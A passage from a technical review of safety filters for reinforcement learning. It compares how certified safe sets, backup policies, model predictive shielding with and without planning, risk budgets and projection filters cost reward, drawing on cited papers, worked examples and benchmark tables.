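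On a dry road, the reward lost by driving at 6 m/s is set loss, because 12 m/s is safe under the actual dynamics. Any filter needs information about the road to recover that reward safely, so a better sensor may help more here than a better algorithm. The designer accepts the loss so that the safety guarantee also holds on ice.

If bounds on the dynamics are unavailable, the filter has to estimate them. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set in which some policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the transition probabilities are an unknown linear combination of known features. From recorded transitions, the algorithm estimates the chance of staying in the set and subtracts a margin for statistical error, which is larger for states and actions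 with few similar examples in the data. It works backwards through the N steps, removes states whose estimated chance is too low, and repeats this on the smaller set until no more states are removed.

These margins can add up. If the algorithm subtracts 0.01 at each of 20 steps, a state that is certain to remain safe gets a certified probability of only about 0.8. For continuous states, the algorithm also calculates only at grid points and subtracts a further margin for the points between them. The certified set therefore leaves out safe states near the boundary and those that the data cover poorly.

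In return, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that each such calculation is conservative with a chosen level of confidence, if the set being tested is fixed in advance and each backward step uses its own independent data. Their practical shield reuses the same data to search for a set and to update it during learning. The proof doesn't cover this version without a further check, so they describe it as a template motivated by the theory.

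### Coarse models and simple shapes

Verifying a detailed model is often too slow, so designers use a simpler, abstract model instead. Krasowski and colleagues require the abstract model to cover all safety-relevant behaviour. It may also include behaviour that never occurs, and the filter must guard against that too.

Suppose the model uses a grid and treats all distances from 9 to 12 metres and all speeds from 12 to 15 m/s as one cell. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and is travelling at 12 m/s at a distance of 11 metres can stop safely, since it needs only 9 metres. But the same cell includes a car travelling at almost 15 m/s at 9 metres, which needs about 14 metres to stop, so the filter has to reject the whole cell, including the safe state. Smaller cells exclude fewer safe states, but halving their width in each of six dimensions multiplies their number by 64.

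Sometimes designers relax the safety requirement instead of refining the model. On a busy road, a filter that had to guarantee no collisions whatever other drivers did might certify almost nothing as safe. Krasowski and colleagues report that practical systems often use legal or passive safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation. This permits more driving, but the gain comes from changing the definition of safety rather than improving the filter.

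Using simple shapes to approximate a system's motion also makes the safe set smaller than necessary. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses boxes to describe where random disturbances may push a system during its backup manoeuvre. The method simulates the manoeuvre many times and, for each time step, fits a box around the deviations from the planned path. The filter accepts a state only if every box avoids failure and the last one lies in a region where another controller can stabilise the system.

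A box is easy to store and check, but its corners may contain states that never occur. If the deviations in two dimensions fill a disc, the smallest box around it is about 21 per cent empty. In four dimensions, the smallest box around a ball is about 69 per cent empty. The filter rejects a manoeuvre if any of this empty space touches an obstacle.

Li and Bastani prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the simulations, a box contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of future outcomes if the number of samples N satisfies

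N ≥ [n·log(2eN/n) + log(4/δ)] / ε²,

where n is the number of state variables. They used 1,500 samples in their experiments. For n = 4 and δ = 0.001, the formula then guarantees only that each box contains about 84 per cent of outcomes. They also computed the boxes once and reused them from other starting states, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantee. Their theorem covers only whether the system remains recoverable after the next step, so even without this shortcut it would not guarantee safety forever.

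The filtered systems had no failures in tests on a pole balanced on a cart and two kinds of simulated vehicle among obstacles. Each experiment used 50 scenarios and three random seeds. In the hardest task, which used a vehicle with car-like steering, the filter reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent compared with the unfiltered policy. The unfiltered policy was often unsafe, so part of this reduction may be due to the safety constraints themselves rather than over-conservatism.

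A second comparison gives better evidence about set loss. Li and Bastani placed the same learned policy behind two filters, one with a backup controller based on a linear approximation of the dynamics and one with a nonlinear controller. The nonlinear backup could bring the pole upright from more combinations of angle and speed. Both filters kept the system safe, but the nonlinear one intervened less and let the policy reach the goal much more often, except with the vehicle whose dynamics were already linear. Li and Bastani measured success rather than return. The policy also had no chance to adapt to either filter, so the difference could overstate the set loss that would remain after retraining.

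Requiring a safe set to be convex can also make it smaller than it needs to be. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the car may be able to steer safely to the left or the right but not go straight. A convex set that contained both safe directions would also contain the unsafe one between them, so the designer has to choose a side. If the shorter route is on the other side, the car takes the longer one every time. Designers often accept this because an optimiser can quickly find the nearest action in a convex set.

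### Training another backup policy

If the backup policy limits the certified set, training an additional backup can enlarge that set. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with RLBUS, an algorithm that starts from several hand-designed backup controllers and trains a neural network as another. Each hand-designed controller can keep the system inside a small terminal set forever.

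At each step, the filter simulates every backup from the current state for a fixed time. Each run's score is its smallest safety margin, where one of the margins is how far inside a terminal set the run ends. A positive score means the backup can recover. The filter certifies a state if at least one backup can recover from it, so the certified set is the union of the individual backups' sets. Among the actions that satisfy a barrier condition for this union, the filter executes the one closest to the task policy's proposal, and near the boundary its actions shift smoothly towards the backup controls.

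The same scores are also the rewards for training the new backup. Every state and action in a simulated run gets the score of the whole run, and the network learns to produce runs with higher scores. The data come from states that the task policy visits, so training enlarges the safe set mainly where the task policy would take the system. This takes far less computation than finding the maximal safe set, because the algorithm skips regions irrelevant to the task.

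A badly trained network cannot make the filter unsafe. Once the system enters a terminal set, the original controller takes over, and the filter ignores the network in any state where its simulated run fails. Rabiee and Safari also require a small positive margin to cover the time between the moments the simulation checks. The original hard guarantee therefore holds throughout training. The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics and sufficiently frequent control updates, so it does not extend to a car on a road with unknown friction.

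The experiment used a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The safety requirement confined its angle to about 2.64 radians either side of upright and its angular speed to 2 radians per second. The two terminal sets were small ellipses, one around upright and one around the horizontal. They cover about 2 per cent of the permitted area, as calculated from the published equations. The simulated backups extended the certified set beyond these ellipses, but not as far as the state with the highest reward, where the pendulum is at rest at 0.8 radians.

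The motor can hold the pendulum at that angle indefinitely, because gravity contributes sin(0.8), or about 0.72 in the model's units, and the motor can supply up to 1.5 in the opposite direction. The state is therefore in the maximal safe set, and the reward lost by excluding it is set loss.

Rabiee and Safari trained the task policy with soft actor-critic in three settings. Without a filter, the policy repeatedly violated the safety requirement. With the two fixed backups, it had no violations but could not reach the best state. With RLBUS, it also had no violations, and its return rose above that of the fixed filter as the certified set expanded to include the best state. In an illustration, the set is much larger after 100 episodes than at the start.

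This is unusually direct evidence that enlarging a certified set can recover reward, but the pendulum has only two state variables, and the designers placed the reward exactly where the original set did not reach. If the best state had been upright, inside one of the original ellipses, the same expansion might have gained very little. The size of a certified set is therefore a poor guide to set loss unless one also knows where the reward is.

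Learned safe sets can also grow in the direction of the task. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cart balances a pole and earns reward for moving in one direction. The learned safe set expanded first in that direction and later approached the maximal safe set. Its boundary comes from a trained network instead of a verified simulation, so it can include unsafe states or, like the over-cautious safety critics that RECREG addresses, exclude safe ones. The task policy was also improving as the set grew, so a rise in return during training would not show how much the larger set contributed.

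### Measuring the dynamics during operation

A car that can estimate road friction doesn't always have to assume the road is icy. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) estimates such hidden properties while the system runs. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. When the robot enters a new environment, a least-squares calculation on recent transitions finds new weights without retraining the networks. The task policy also receives these weights as inputs, so it can adapt its behaviour.

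The shield uses conformal prediction to add a margin based on recent prediction errors. In the basic version, with 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 per cent, the margin is the 98th smallest error. If future errors behave like past ones, the next error will stay within the margin at least 98 per cent of the time. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the threshold when conditions change.

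If the robot is far enough from danger, the shield lets the task policy act without further checks. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts 2LΓ from each predicted safety margin, where Γ is the conformal error bound and L measures how quickly the safety margin can change with the state. If L = 1, the shield requires 10 centimetres of clearance when Γ is 5 centimetres, and 40 when Γ is 20. Better predictions lower Γ, so the shield permits more actions, which could reduce the set loss. The shield picks at random from the highest-scoring safe candidates, or takes the least dangerous candidate if none passes.

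This replaces a hard guarantee with a bound on how often violations occur. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ). Here δ is the failure rate of the prediction bound, and ε̄ accounts for steps on which the shield has no safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0, this permits an average of 20 violations per 1,000 steps. The theorem allows ε̄ to be as high as 1, in which case the bound permits a violation on every step.

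ε̄ is important because the shield typically predicts only one or two steps ahead, since errors accumulate over longer predictions. A car 9 metres from an obstacle at 15 m/s could pass a check of the next tenth of a second, even though it needs 14 metres to stop under hard braking. Unlike a recoverable set, this shield does not rule out such states in advance. Some of the freedom it gives the task policy may therefore come from weaker protection.

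Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots in four Safety Gymnasium tasks. During training, they drew values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from 0.3 to 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and more obstacles. Each method trained for 2 million steps with three random seeds, and each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes. The six baselines received the true hidden parameters, while the adaptive method had to infer them.

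The adaptive shield performed best when combined with a training objective that discourages actions near which the expected future cost is high. Together they balanced return and violations better than the baselines, both in training and in the harder tests. The full safety check ran on between 7 and 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task. The shield may have intervened less often than this, since the policy's actions can pass the full check. The method increased running time per episode by about 5 per cent in the fastest case and 39 per cent in one of the slower ones.

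None of the six baselines was a shield with a fixed worst-case margin, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but does not measure how much of the lost safe set online estimation recovered. Measuring that would require comparing the same shield with and without its updated dynamics model at the same violation rate.

### Carrying a risk budget

If the requirement limits expected cost rather than forbidding every failure, blocking all risky actions is too strict. *ProSh* gives an example with a cost limit of 0.5, in which the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. A classic shield would block the costly action, so it could never produce this policy. A filter that lets each run accumulate cost up to the limit would also fail, because one of the possible runs costs more than 0.5.

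ProSh instead adds to the state a risk budget x, the expected future cost that the policy may still incur. For each action, the policy proposes a budget for the steps after it. This budget must be at least the lowest cost achievable after that action, as estimated by a learned backup critic. If the average budget across the possible choices exceeds x, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

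Suppose the remaining budget is 0.10, the task policy proposes an action that needs 0.30, and the safest action needs 0.05. The shield takes the safest action with probability 0.8 and the proposed one with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, which is exactly the remaining budget. A filter that treated 0.10 as a limit on each action would always reject the proposed action.

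The guarantee covers expected cost, so an individual run may exceed the limit. It also depends on the critic's accuracy. The main error term in the bound is twice as large in the AAMAS 2026 version of *ProSh* as in the earlier preprint's summary of results. With the experiments' cost discount factor of 0.995, a critic error of 0.01 could add 4 to the expected discounted cost. Starting with a budget below the limit leaves room for such errors but reduces the available reward.

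The proof that shielded policies can match the best return applies only to deterministic environments. In these environments, each action leads to a single known next state, so the policy can assign exactly the right budget to that state.

In a random environment, the policy assigns a budget to an action before the next state is known. ProSh then gives each possible next state its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. This keeps the average budget correct but may allow risk in states where it brings no reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the total cost limit is 0.5. In each room the agent can avoid all cost or take a risky action that costs 1. The risky action gives a reward of 10 in the first room and 0 in the second.

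The best policy always takes the risk in the first room and never in the second, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 5. If we ignore discounting, ProSh gives each room a budget of 0.5, so the agent can take the risk only half the time in the first room. Its expected reward is 2.5, and the second room's budget is wasted. The cost guarantee still holds, but the agent loses half the achievable reward even with a perfect critic. The preprint proposes learning how valuable risk is in each next state, which would let the agent divide the budget unequally, but leaves this to future work.

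The experiments covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each, and runs typically lasted 1 million steps. The cost limit was 10 in four tasks and 5 in the two Goal tasks. In the half-cheetah running task, ProSh stayed within the limit throughout and earned more than the three baselines that learn only from their current policy's data. In the hopper task, ProSh and the competing method PPO-Saute both stayed within the limit, but PPO-Saute earned more. In the Goal task with the simpler robot, ProSh earned less than two baselines that exceeded the limit. In the Goal task with the car, ProSh's average cost stayed within the limit, but the variation between seeds extended above it.

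PPO-Saute also tracks a safety budget, but it aims to keep each run within the limit. It earned very little reward in both Goal tasks. This is consistent with a limit on every run reducing reward more than a limit on the average, although the two methods also use different learning algorithms. The hopper result suggests the opposite, so the experiments do not establish how much reward limiting only the average would gain.

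## Backup policies that ignore the task

Even a filter with a large certified set can lose reward because of the action it substitutes. Most backup policies aim only to bring the system to a safe state, usually a standstill, and ignore the goal. A robot may therefore stop in front of an obstacle and stay there, even though its filter would have allowed it to steer around it.

### Model predictive shielding

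Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced the standard filter of this kind, for systems with known and deterministic dynamics. At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the task policy's action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a region where the backup can keep the system safe forever, without a failure on the way, the shield executes the task policy's action.
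4. If the simulation fails or runs out of steps, the shield executes the backup policy's action instead.

The shield repeats the whole check at the next step, so the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes. A running robot that has to slow down therefore does not have to stop completely.

The system starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup passes this simulation. Every action the shield accepts leads to another recoverable state. When the shield refuses an action, the backup begins a manoeuvre that the shield has already verified. This argument holds for any task policy. If the computer runs out of time during a check, the shield can safely refuse the action.

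Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy drives the system towards a resting point, such as a quadcopter hovering or a walking robot standing upright, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. The recovery policy can be as simple as braking, or it can be trained with reinforcement learning.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The shielded cart was always safe but covered less distance than the unshielded one. The shielded cart covered even less distance without a recovery policy, because it could not leave the small region in which the equilibrium policy works.

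The lost distance looks like over-conservatism in these 200-step runs, because the unshielded policy was also safe. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the same policy's safety probability fell to almost zero, so some of its extra distance in the short runs may have come from movements that would have led to a fall later. A requirement covering all future time forbids such movements.

### A robot that stops and stays stopped

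Suppose the warehouse robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, and its backup policy brakes. The robot is at rest 0.4 metres from the crate, with the goal on the other side. The task policy proposes full acceleration towards the goal. In half a second, the robot would cover 0.25 metres and reach 1 m/s, and it would need another 0.25 metres to stop. That total of 0.5 metres exceeds the 0.4 metres available, so the shield blocks the action and the backup keeps the robot at rest.

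At the next step, the robot is in the same state, so a deterministic task policy outputs the same action and the shield blocks it again. This repeats until training changes the policy or the episode ends.

The same shield would allow full sideways acceleration if the robot had half a metre of free floor on that side, so the route around the crate is inside the certified set. The robot is stuck because the task policy outputs only the forward move and the backup policy only holds the robot in place.

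A backup policy that retreats can also prevent progress. In an experiment in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, and the backup policy moved the robot into a pocket at the side. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and did not reach the goal, although the task controller drove the robot on 55.3 per cent of steps.

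With gatekeeper, which also considers later switches to the backup, the robot waited in the pocket for one pass and then drove to the goal. The task controller was active on 87.5 per cent of steps. These figures are averages over five trials with fixed controllers, so they don't reflect any effects of learning.

Gatekeeper helps in the hallway because the task controller's own route becomes safe once the obstacle has passed. It would not help the robot in front of the crate, because it only changes when the robot switches between the two existing policies, and the task policy's route leads into the crate regardless of when the switch happens.

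### Recovery regret

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of what such overrides cost. Recovery regret is

RR = E over s ~ ρ of [ I(s) · ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b(s)) ) ],

where:

- **b(s)** is the backup policy's action in state s.
- **I(s)** is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup in state s, and 0 otherwise.
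- **V\*(s)** is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from s.
- **Q\*(s, b(s))** is the expected return if the system takes the backup's action once and then behaves optimally. The difference V\* − Q\* is therefore the cost of a single override.
- **ρ** weights states by how often the shielded system visits them. A visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier visits count for more and all the weights add up to 1.

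Suppose the stuck robot is six steps from a reward of 100, with no other rewards and γ = 0.9. Its best return is 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59.0. Waiting one step first reduces that to about 53.1, so one override loses 5.9 in return. If the robot reaches this state at step 10 and never leaves, the state has a total weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the recovery regret is about 2.1.

This value looks low for a robot that never reaches its goal because recovery regret is an average per step. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives the robot's entire loss in discounted return from the start of the episode, about 20.6. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which implies that for any shielded policy, recovery regret divided by 1 − γ is the part of the total loss that arises on override steps.

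Recovery regret depends on the task policy as well as the backup. If the robot learns to propose the sideways move, the shield never hands over control and the regret falls to zero, with the same shield and backup. The regret is therefore part of the learning loss, because J_filter, the best return available behind this filter, already accounts for the route round the crate.

The published definition of regret needs one change to fit this category exactly. V\* is the optimal value over all policies, including unsafe ones, so the regret can also include reward lost by obeying the constraint when violating it would earn more. It can also include reward lost because the best safe route lies outside the certified set. Replacing V\* and Q\* with the best values achievable with the filter in place would exclude both.

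### Why training may never find the way round

According to the theorem by Oh and colleagues, a suitable algorithm eventually learns the best policy that a filter allows, but only if it explores thoroughly. A backup policy can make this exploration very slow by undoing the robot's progress.

Suppose a robot must take five acceptable actions in a row to pass through an opening, and the backup policy pushes it back outside after any refusal. If an untrained policy proposes an acceptable action 10 per cent of the time, the robot gets through once in 100,000 attempts on average. Until it does, the training data contain nothing from the other side, so the critic cannot learn that passing through leads to the goal, and the policy receives little training signal to go there.

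Banerjee and colleagues observed a similar pattern in many of their tasks, where the standard shield intervened more often as training went on. The policy explored less and followed the direct path to the goal more closely, so it met obstacles and the shield blocked it repeatedly. In the hardest task, most runs could not get past the first of two gates by the end of training.

### Planning the recovery

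Dynamic model predictive shielding, which Banerjee and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the same safety check but responds differently to a refusal. A planner searches for the sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

subject to the condition that the original backup could recover from every state the plan visits. The shield executes only the first action and checks the task policy's next proposal as usual. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the original backup takes over.

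The model supplies the rewards for the first n steps. The last term comes from the task policy's critic, which estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the critic's purpose with a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. A puddle on the right would reduce its reward, but it lies beyond the planning horizon. The critic has learned that states on that side lead to lower returns, so the planner sends the robot left.

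The planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated futures and extends the most promising branches. It samples ten actions at each of 100 points in the tree, discards those that lead to unrecoverable states, and uses the critic to give each new branch an initial value.

The plan's first action leads to a recoverable state, so the standard shield would have accepted it from the task policy. Both shields therefore permit the same behaviour and have the same J_filter. Any difference in their final returns is a difference in learning loss, so experiments that compare them isolate that loss. Because the permitted behaviour is the same, planning cannot reduce set loss. For example, if the backup cannot recover from a narrow gap, the planner cannot send the robot through it.

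The planner also changes what the task policy learns. After each refusal, the algorithm stores two records. The first contains the state and the refused action, with a large negative reward. The second contains the action the robot took instead, the next state and the real reward. In front of the crate, the policy would learn that moving forward is bad and that moving sideways leads somewhere useful. With a halting backup, the second record would show only that the robot stood still.

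### A bound on the regret

Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. In any one state, the planner's action costs at most

2Bγⁿ + e

compared with the best action. B is the critic's largest error over the states that the robot could reach in n steps, and e is the amount by which the plan's score falls short of the best possible score.

Only the last term of a plan's score is an estimate, so the score is wrong by at most Bγⁿ. The chosen plan's score may be too high by that amount and the best plan's score too low by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.

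The theorem assumes that the planner eventually finds a plan if one exists, and that e approaches zero as the number of samples grows. In that limit, the order of the bound depends on further conditions:

| Conditions | Order of the bound |
|---|---|
| The critic is within ε of the true optimal values everywhere | εγⁿ |
| Rewards are bounded, the states and actions form a closed and bounded set, and the critic is continuous | γⁿ |
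| The critic and the true values change at a limited rate, each step moves the state a limited distance, and the starting states and actions are bounded | nγⁿ |

The factor γⁿ barely tightens the bound at short horizons. With the common choice γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is about 0.95, so a five-step horizon tightens the bound by only 5 per cent compared with relying on the critic alone. Halving the bound would take 69 steps. A more accurate critic would improve the bound much more than a slightly longer plan.

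The proof also leaves out the requirement that every planned state be recoverable. It compares the planner with the best possible action sequence. If that sequence passes through states that the backup cannot certify, e does not approach zero, however many samples the planner takes. The argument works if the planner is instead compared with the best policy that the filter allows. The theorem then bounds the part of the learning loss caused by overrides, but not set loss.

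### Results on thirteen benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two shields on 13 benchmarks, with five random seeds each and a planning horizon of five steps. Five of the benchmarks have a fixed environment: two navigation tasks with an obstacle, a car that must climb a hill, and two road tasks with a speed limit.

The other eight have moving obstacles. In dynamic-obst, obstacles circle on the path to the goal. In single-gate, a rotating wall with one opening surrounds the goal. Double-gates has two such walls, and double-gates+ makes them thicker, which leaves the robot less time to pass. Each of these four tasks has a version for a double integrator (DI), which can accelerate in any direction, and one for a differential-drive robot (DD), which steers with two independently driven wheels.

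The table gives mean returns with standard deviations, and the mean number of overrides per episode, from tests after training.

| Benchmark | Return, with planner | Return, standard | Overrides, with planner | Overrides, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | 32.7 ± 0.3 | 8.6 ± 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| obstacle2 | 20.2 ± 15.2 | −1.8 ± 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| mount-car | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
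| road | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| road2d | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| dynamic-obst (DI) | 13.2 ± 0.0 | −1.3 ± 1.9 | 9.3 | 144.1 |
| single-gate (DI) | 11.6 ± 0.0 | 11.6 ± 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| double-gates (DI) | 12.7 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.1 | 4.5 | 28.3 |
| double-gates+ (DI) | 13.0 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.1 | 24.2 | 239.8 |
| dynamic-obst (DD) | 7.4 ± 3.7 | 6.3 ± 2.1 | 105.2 | 144.9 |
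| single-gate (DD) | 11.5 ± 0.1 | 11.4 ± 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| double-gates (DD) | 13.1 ± 0.5 | 10.9 ± 1.8 | 5.5 | 52.5 |
| double-gates+ (DD) | 13.0 ± 0.6 | 8.5 ± 2.3 | 18.4 | 106.2 |

Among the tasks with moving obstacles, the planner raised the return most in dynamic-obst and double-gates+ with the double integrator. In double-gates+, the standard shield intervened about 240 times in episodes of at most 500 steps, and the return was slightly negative. The backup pushed the robot out whenever it tried to enter the first gate, whereas the planner moved it through. Early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate, the robot sometimes got stuck at the second gate for a long time, but the experience it gained there improved both the critic and the policy.

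In single-gate, the two shields earned nearly the same return. The trained policies rarely triggered either shield, so what it did after rejecting an action had little effect. In dynamic-obst with the differential-drive robot, the returns differed by 1.1, which is small compared with the variation between seeds.

On mount-car, the standard shield earned more reward (85.1 versus 81.2). Neither trained policy triggered an override in the tests, so the difference must come from what the policies learned during training. Banerjee and colleagues do not explain it.

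The obstacle task shows over-conservatism unusually clearly. The obstacle is beside the direct route, and three methods without a filter earned about 32.8 with no violations. Meeting the safety requirement therefore sacrifices almost no reward, and the standard shield's shortfall of 24 is avoidable. The shield's large standard deviation suggests that this shortfall comes from a single bad run. Four runs near 32.6 and one near −87 would produce both the mean and the deviation in the table.

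In obstacle2, where the obstacle blocks the direct route, the standard shield ended with a return of −1.8 and no overrides. The planner averaged 20.2 behind the same filter, so much higher returns were possible. Recovery regret was zero despite this loss because it counts only the steps on which the shield intervenes.

In all eight tasks with moving obstacles, the three unfiltered methods earned negative average returns and did worse than even the standard shield. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for violations, from which the policies learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

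The paper's summary figures only partly agree with its tables. It reports 76 per cent fewer overrides, which matches the tables' averages for the eight tasks with moving obstacles (21.3 against 90.4), but its text gives these averages as 24.7 and 124.1. It also reports 29 per cent higher returns, but in the tables the increase is 65 per cent for the tasks with moving obstacles, 30 per cent for the fixed environments and 41 per cent for all 13 tasks. The percentages for returns mean little because the tasks use different reward scales and some returns are negative.

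### What the planner needs

The planner needs a perfect deterministic model to predict rewards and to check whether the backup could recover. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that this family of shields also needs a representation of the safe states.

Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds for each step on which the shield intervened. At the intervention rates in the table, this adds about 8 seconds to an average episode with moving obstacles, and 42 seconds in dynamic-obst with the differential-drive robot. Outside a simulation, which can pause for planning, a rotating wall would keep moving during these delays. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python code on a single processor thread, so a faster implementation is possible, but the computation would still grow roughly exponentially with the horizon, as they confirmed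 for horizons from two to nine steps.

They also compared horizons of one, five and nine steps in double-gates+ with the double integrator. With a horizon of one, the return was much lower and the shield intervened much more often. Learning was faster with a horizon of nine than with five, but final performance was the same.

A likely explanation for the large gap between one step and five is that five simulated steps can reveal a way through an opening before the critic has learned that it exists. The factor γⁿ cannot explain the gap if γ is close to 1, because it barely changes between n = 1 and n = 5.

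### Later methods and noisy systems

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a related idea after training, in environments with finitely many states and actions. The shield checks whether the task policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the policy's Q-values for nearby states and updates the copy in simulation, where the shield replaces every unsafe action. The robot then chooses its action from the updated copy, subject to a final safety check.

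The robot can therefore account for future overrides before it reaches the obstacle. Jin and colleagues found that even short horizons could be enough to identify the best path in grid worlds, without further training when the environment changed. They argue that the updated values converge to the best safe ones, assuming a complete model, a static environment and a horizon that covers every reachable state.

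Random disturbances make the recovery check much harder, because the shield may have to simulate the backup many times, as Li and Bastani did. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, quotes a formula for the number of simulations needed. For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per step and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 460,000 simulations per check, although the paper prints 46,000. A planner that checked 1,000 states for one decision would need about 460 million simulations.

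Goodall avoids sampling by learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. For each step of the backup manoeuvre, the shield calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the system's state. It accepts the task policy's action if all the ellipsoids exclude failure states and the last one lies inside the region where the backup can keep the system safe. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on well-calibrated models. Some violations occurred early in training, before the models had enough data.

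The backup is still a fixed linear controller that ignores the task, but it interferes less with learning. The task policy trains on short runs inside the learned model, where the shield does not intervene. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, the algorithm ends it and sets the later rewards to zero. The policy can therefore practise a route round an obstacle even if the backup keeps interrupting that route in the real system. The model's data still come from the shielded system, so its predictions are less certain where the backup keeps the robot from going.

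Goodall compared this method with both versions of model predictive shielding on ten tasks, with five runs each. In one of the two hardest obstacle tasks, it earned 15.5, against 11.3 with the planner and −1.1 with the standard shield. In the other, the scores were 4.7, 4.3 and −0.7, respectively. In a version of the cart task that rewards movement, it earned only 30.7, against 65.1 with the planner and 43.2 with the standard shield. The two older methods had an easier problem, with exact models and no noise. Several of their scores are also identical or nearly identical to those in the 2024 paper, so the comparison may not independently replicate the planner's advantage.

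On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, all three shields earned a reward of exactly 1,000. This is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, with nothing added for moving forward. Goodall's shield intervened at every step. Goodall attributes the result to the backup controller and the small region in which it could be verified. The planner had no advantage, as one would expect when the verified region leaves almost no room to move.

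## Projection to the nearest safe action

A braking backup discards a rejected proposal entirely, while projection changes it only as far as the safety check requires. Projection can still lose reward, because the nearest safe action can yield much less than a safe action slightly further away. It also maps many different unsafe proposals to the same executed action, which can obscure the direction in which the task policy should improve.

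### How the filter finds the nearest action

An action with several components, such as acceleration and steering, is a vector u = (u₁, u₂). Given a state s and a proposal u, the filter solves

φ(s, u) = the action ũ in B(s) that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖²,

where B(s) is the set of actions that the filter can verify as safe and ‖ũ − u‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions. With a single linear constraint such as u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, no search is necessary. The filter takes half of any excess over 1 from each component.

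Control barrier functions give linear constraints of this kind. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, require that h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)·h(s), so the barrier value h may fall by at most a fraction η in one step. Suppose h is 2, η is 0.1, and the model predicts that the action will change h to 2 − 0.2(u₁ + u₂). The new value must be at least 1.8, so the filter accepts only actions with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.

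The prediction may be wrong, so Kushwaha and Biron add a safety margin to the right-hand side. In this example, a margin of 0.1 would tighten the constraint to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.5. Such margins can greatly reduce return. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, their trained policies broke the limit in about 80 per cent of episodes. Margins two to four times larger reduced this to 0.1 per cent, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318. Unfiltered policies trained with a penalty for speeding earned about 2,700 and broke the limit on 0.0 per cent of steps, so the speed limit itself does not require such a loss. Kushwaha and Biron did not retrain the filtered policies with the larger margins, so the lost return combines set loss and learning loss.

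A barrier condition on the next step can also fail to account for manoeuvres that take several steps. In one navigation task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter often found no action that met the condition, so it chose the one that violated it least, and the robot was unsafe in 26 per cent of episodes.

Filters based on predictive control plan further ahead. The one in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) searches for a sequence of 20 actions, covering 0.4 seconds of a small drone's flight. Every state the drone might reach under the plan, allowing for disturbances, must satisfy the constraints, and the plan must end in a terminal set. Of these plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the action the policy proposed. It can also minimise the corrections to the first few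 actions jointly. Minimising the corrections to two actions instead of one made the drone jerk less between the policy's commands and the filter's.

### Why nearest is not best

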